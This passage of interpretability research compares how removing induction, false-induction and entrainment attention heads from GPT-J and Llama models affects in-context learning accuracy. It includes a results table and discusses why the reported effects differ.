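| Heads removed | Share of all heads | Test | Change in accuracy, in points |
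|---|---|---|---|
| False induction heads, GPT-J | 1% | Correct examples, ordinary labels | −1.3 |
| Entrainment heads for capitals, Llama-3.1-8B | 3.5% | MMLU exam questions | −0.8 |
| Top induction heads, Llama-3-8B | 1% | Film reviews, ordinary labels | −2.1 |
| Top induction heads, Llama-3-8B | 1% | Film reviews, "Foo" and "Bar" | −23.3 |
| Top induction heads, Llama-3-8B | 1% | Repeating letter pairs, "Foo" and "Bar" | −31.6 |

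The number of heads removed can't explain the contrast. The entrainment set is more than three times as large as the top 1 per cent of induction heads, in a model with the same number of heads, yet removing it reduced performance far less on the tests in question. The number does matter among heads chosen by the same method. On the two-label word pairs, removing 10 induction heads lowered accuracy by 3 points and removing 31 lowered it by 30. Halawi and colleagues removed only five heads, so we can infer little from their result about the effect of removing every head of that kind.

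The method of choosing heads explains some of the difference. A prefix-matching score picks out the strongest copiers, regardless of how the model uses them. The search for entrainment heads rewarded a larger lead for the right answer, so it should have avoided heads that the model needs for recalling facts. But the context in its prompts contained a wrong answer and never the right one, so the search could switch off a useful copying head without penalty.

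Differences between the tests probably explain most of the difference in results. The two film-review rows are the clearest evidence because they differ only in their labels. With ordinary labels, the drop in performance is close to GPT-J's drop without its false induction heads, which was also measured with ordinary labels. A model that has already learned what "positive" means can do without the heads that read labels. The tests of entrainment heads also rarely required useful copying, so they were unlikely to show much harm from removing those heads.

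When Zheng and Shi tested useful copying on tasks with invented mappings, removing their shared heads moderately reduced performance. The drop was much smaller than the largest drops that Crosbie and Shutova reported, although the lenient top-ten criterion may have hidden some of the damage.

The comparison is also less exact because some of the large losses may come from function vector heads that score high for induction too, and some of the small losses may be small because backup heads compensated for the removed ones. A more direct comparison would remove GPT-J's five false induction heads while the model learns "Foo" and "Bar" from correct examples. That task requires exactly what those heads do, so the loss could be well above 1.3 points.
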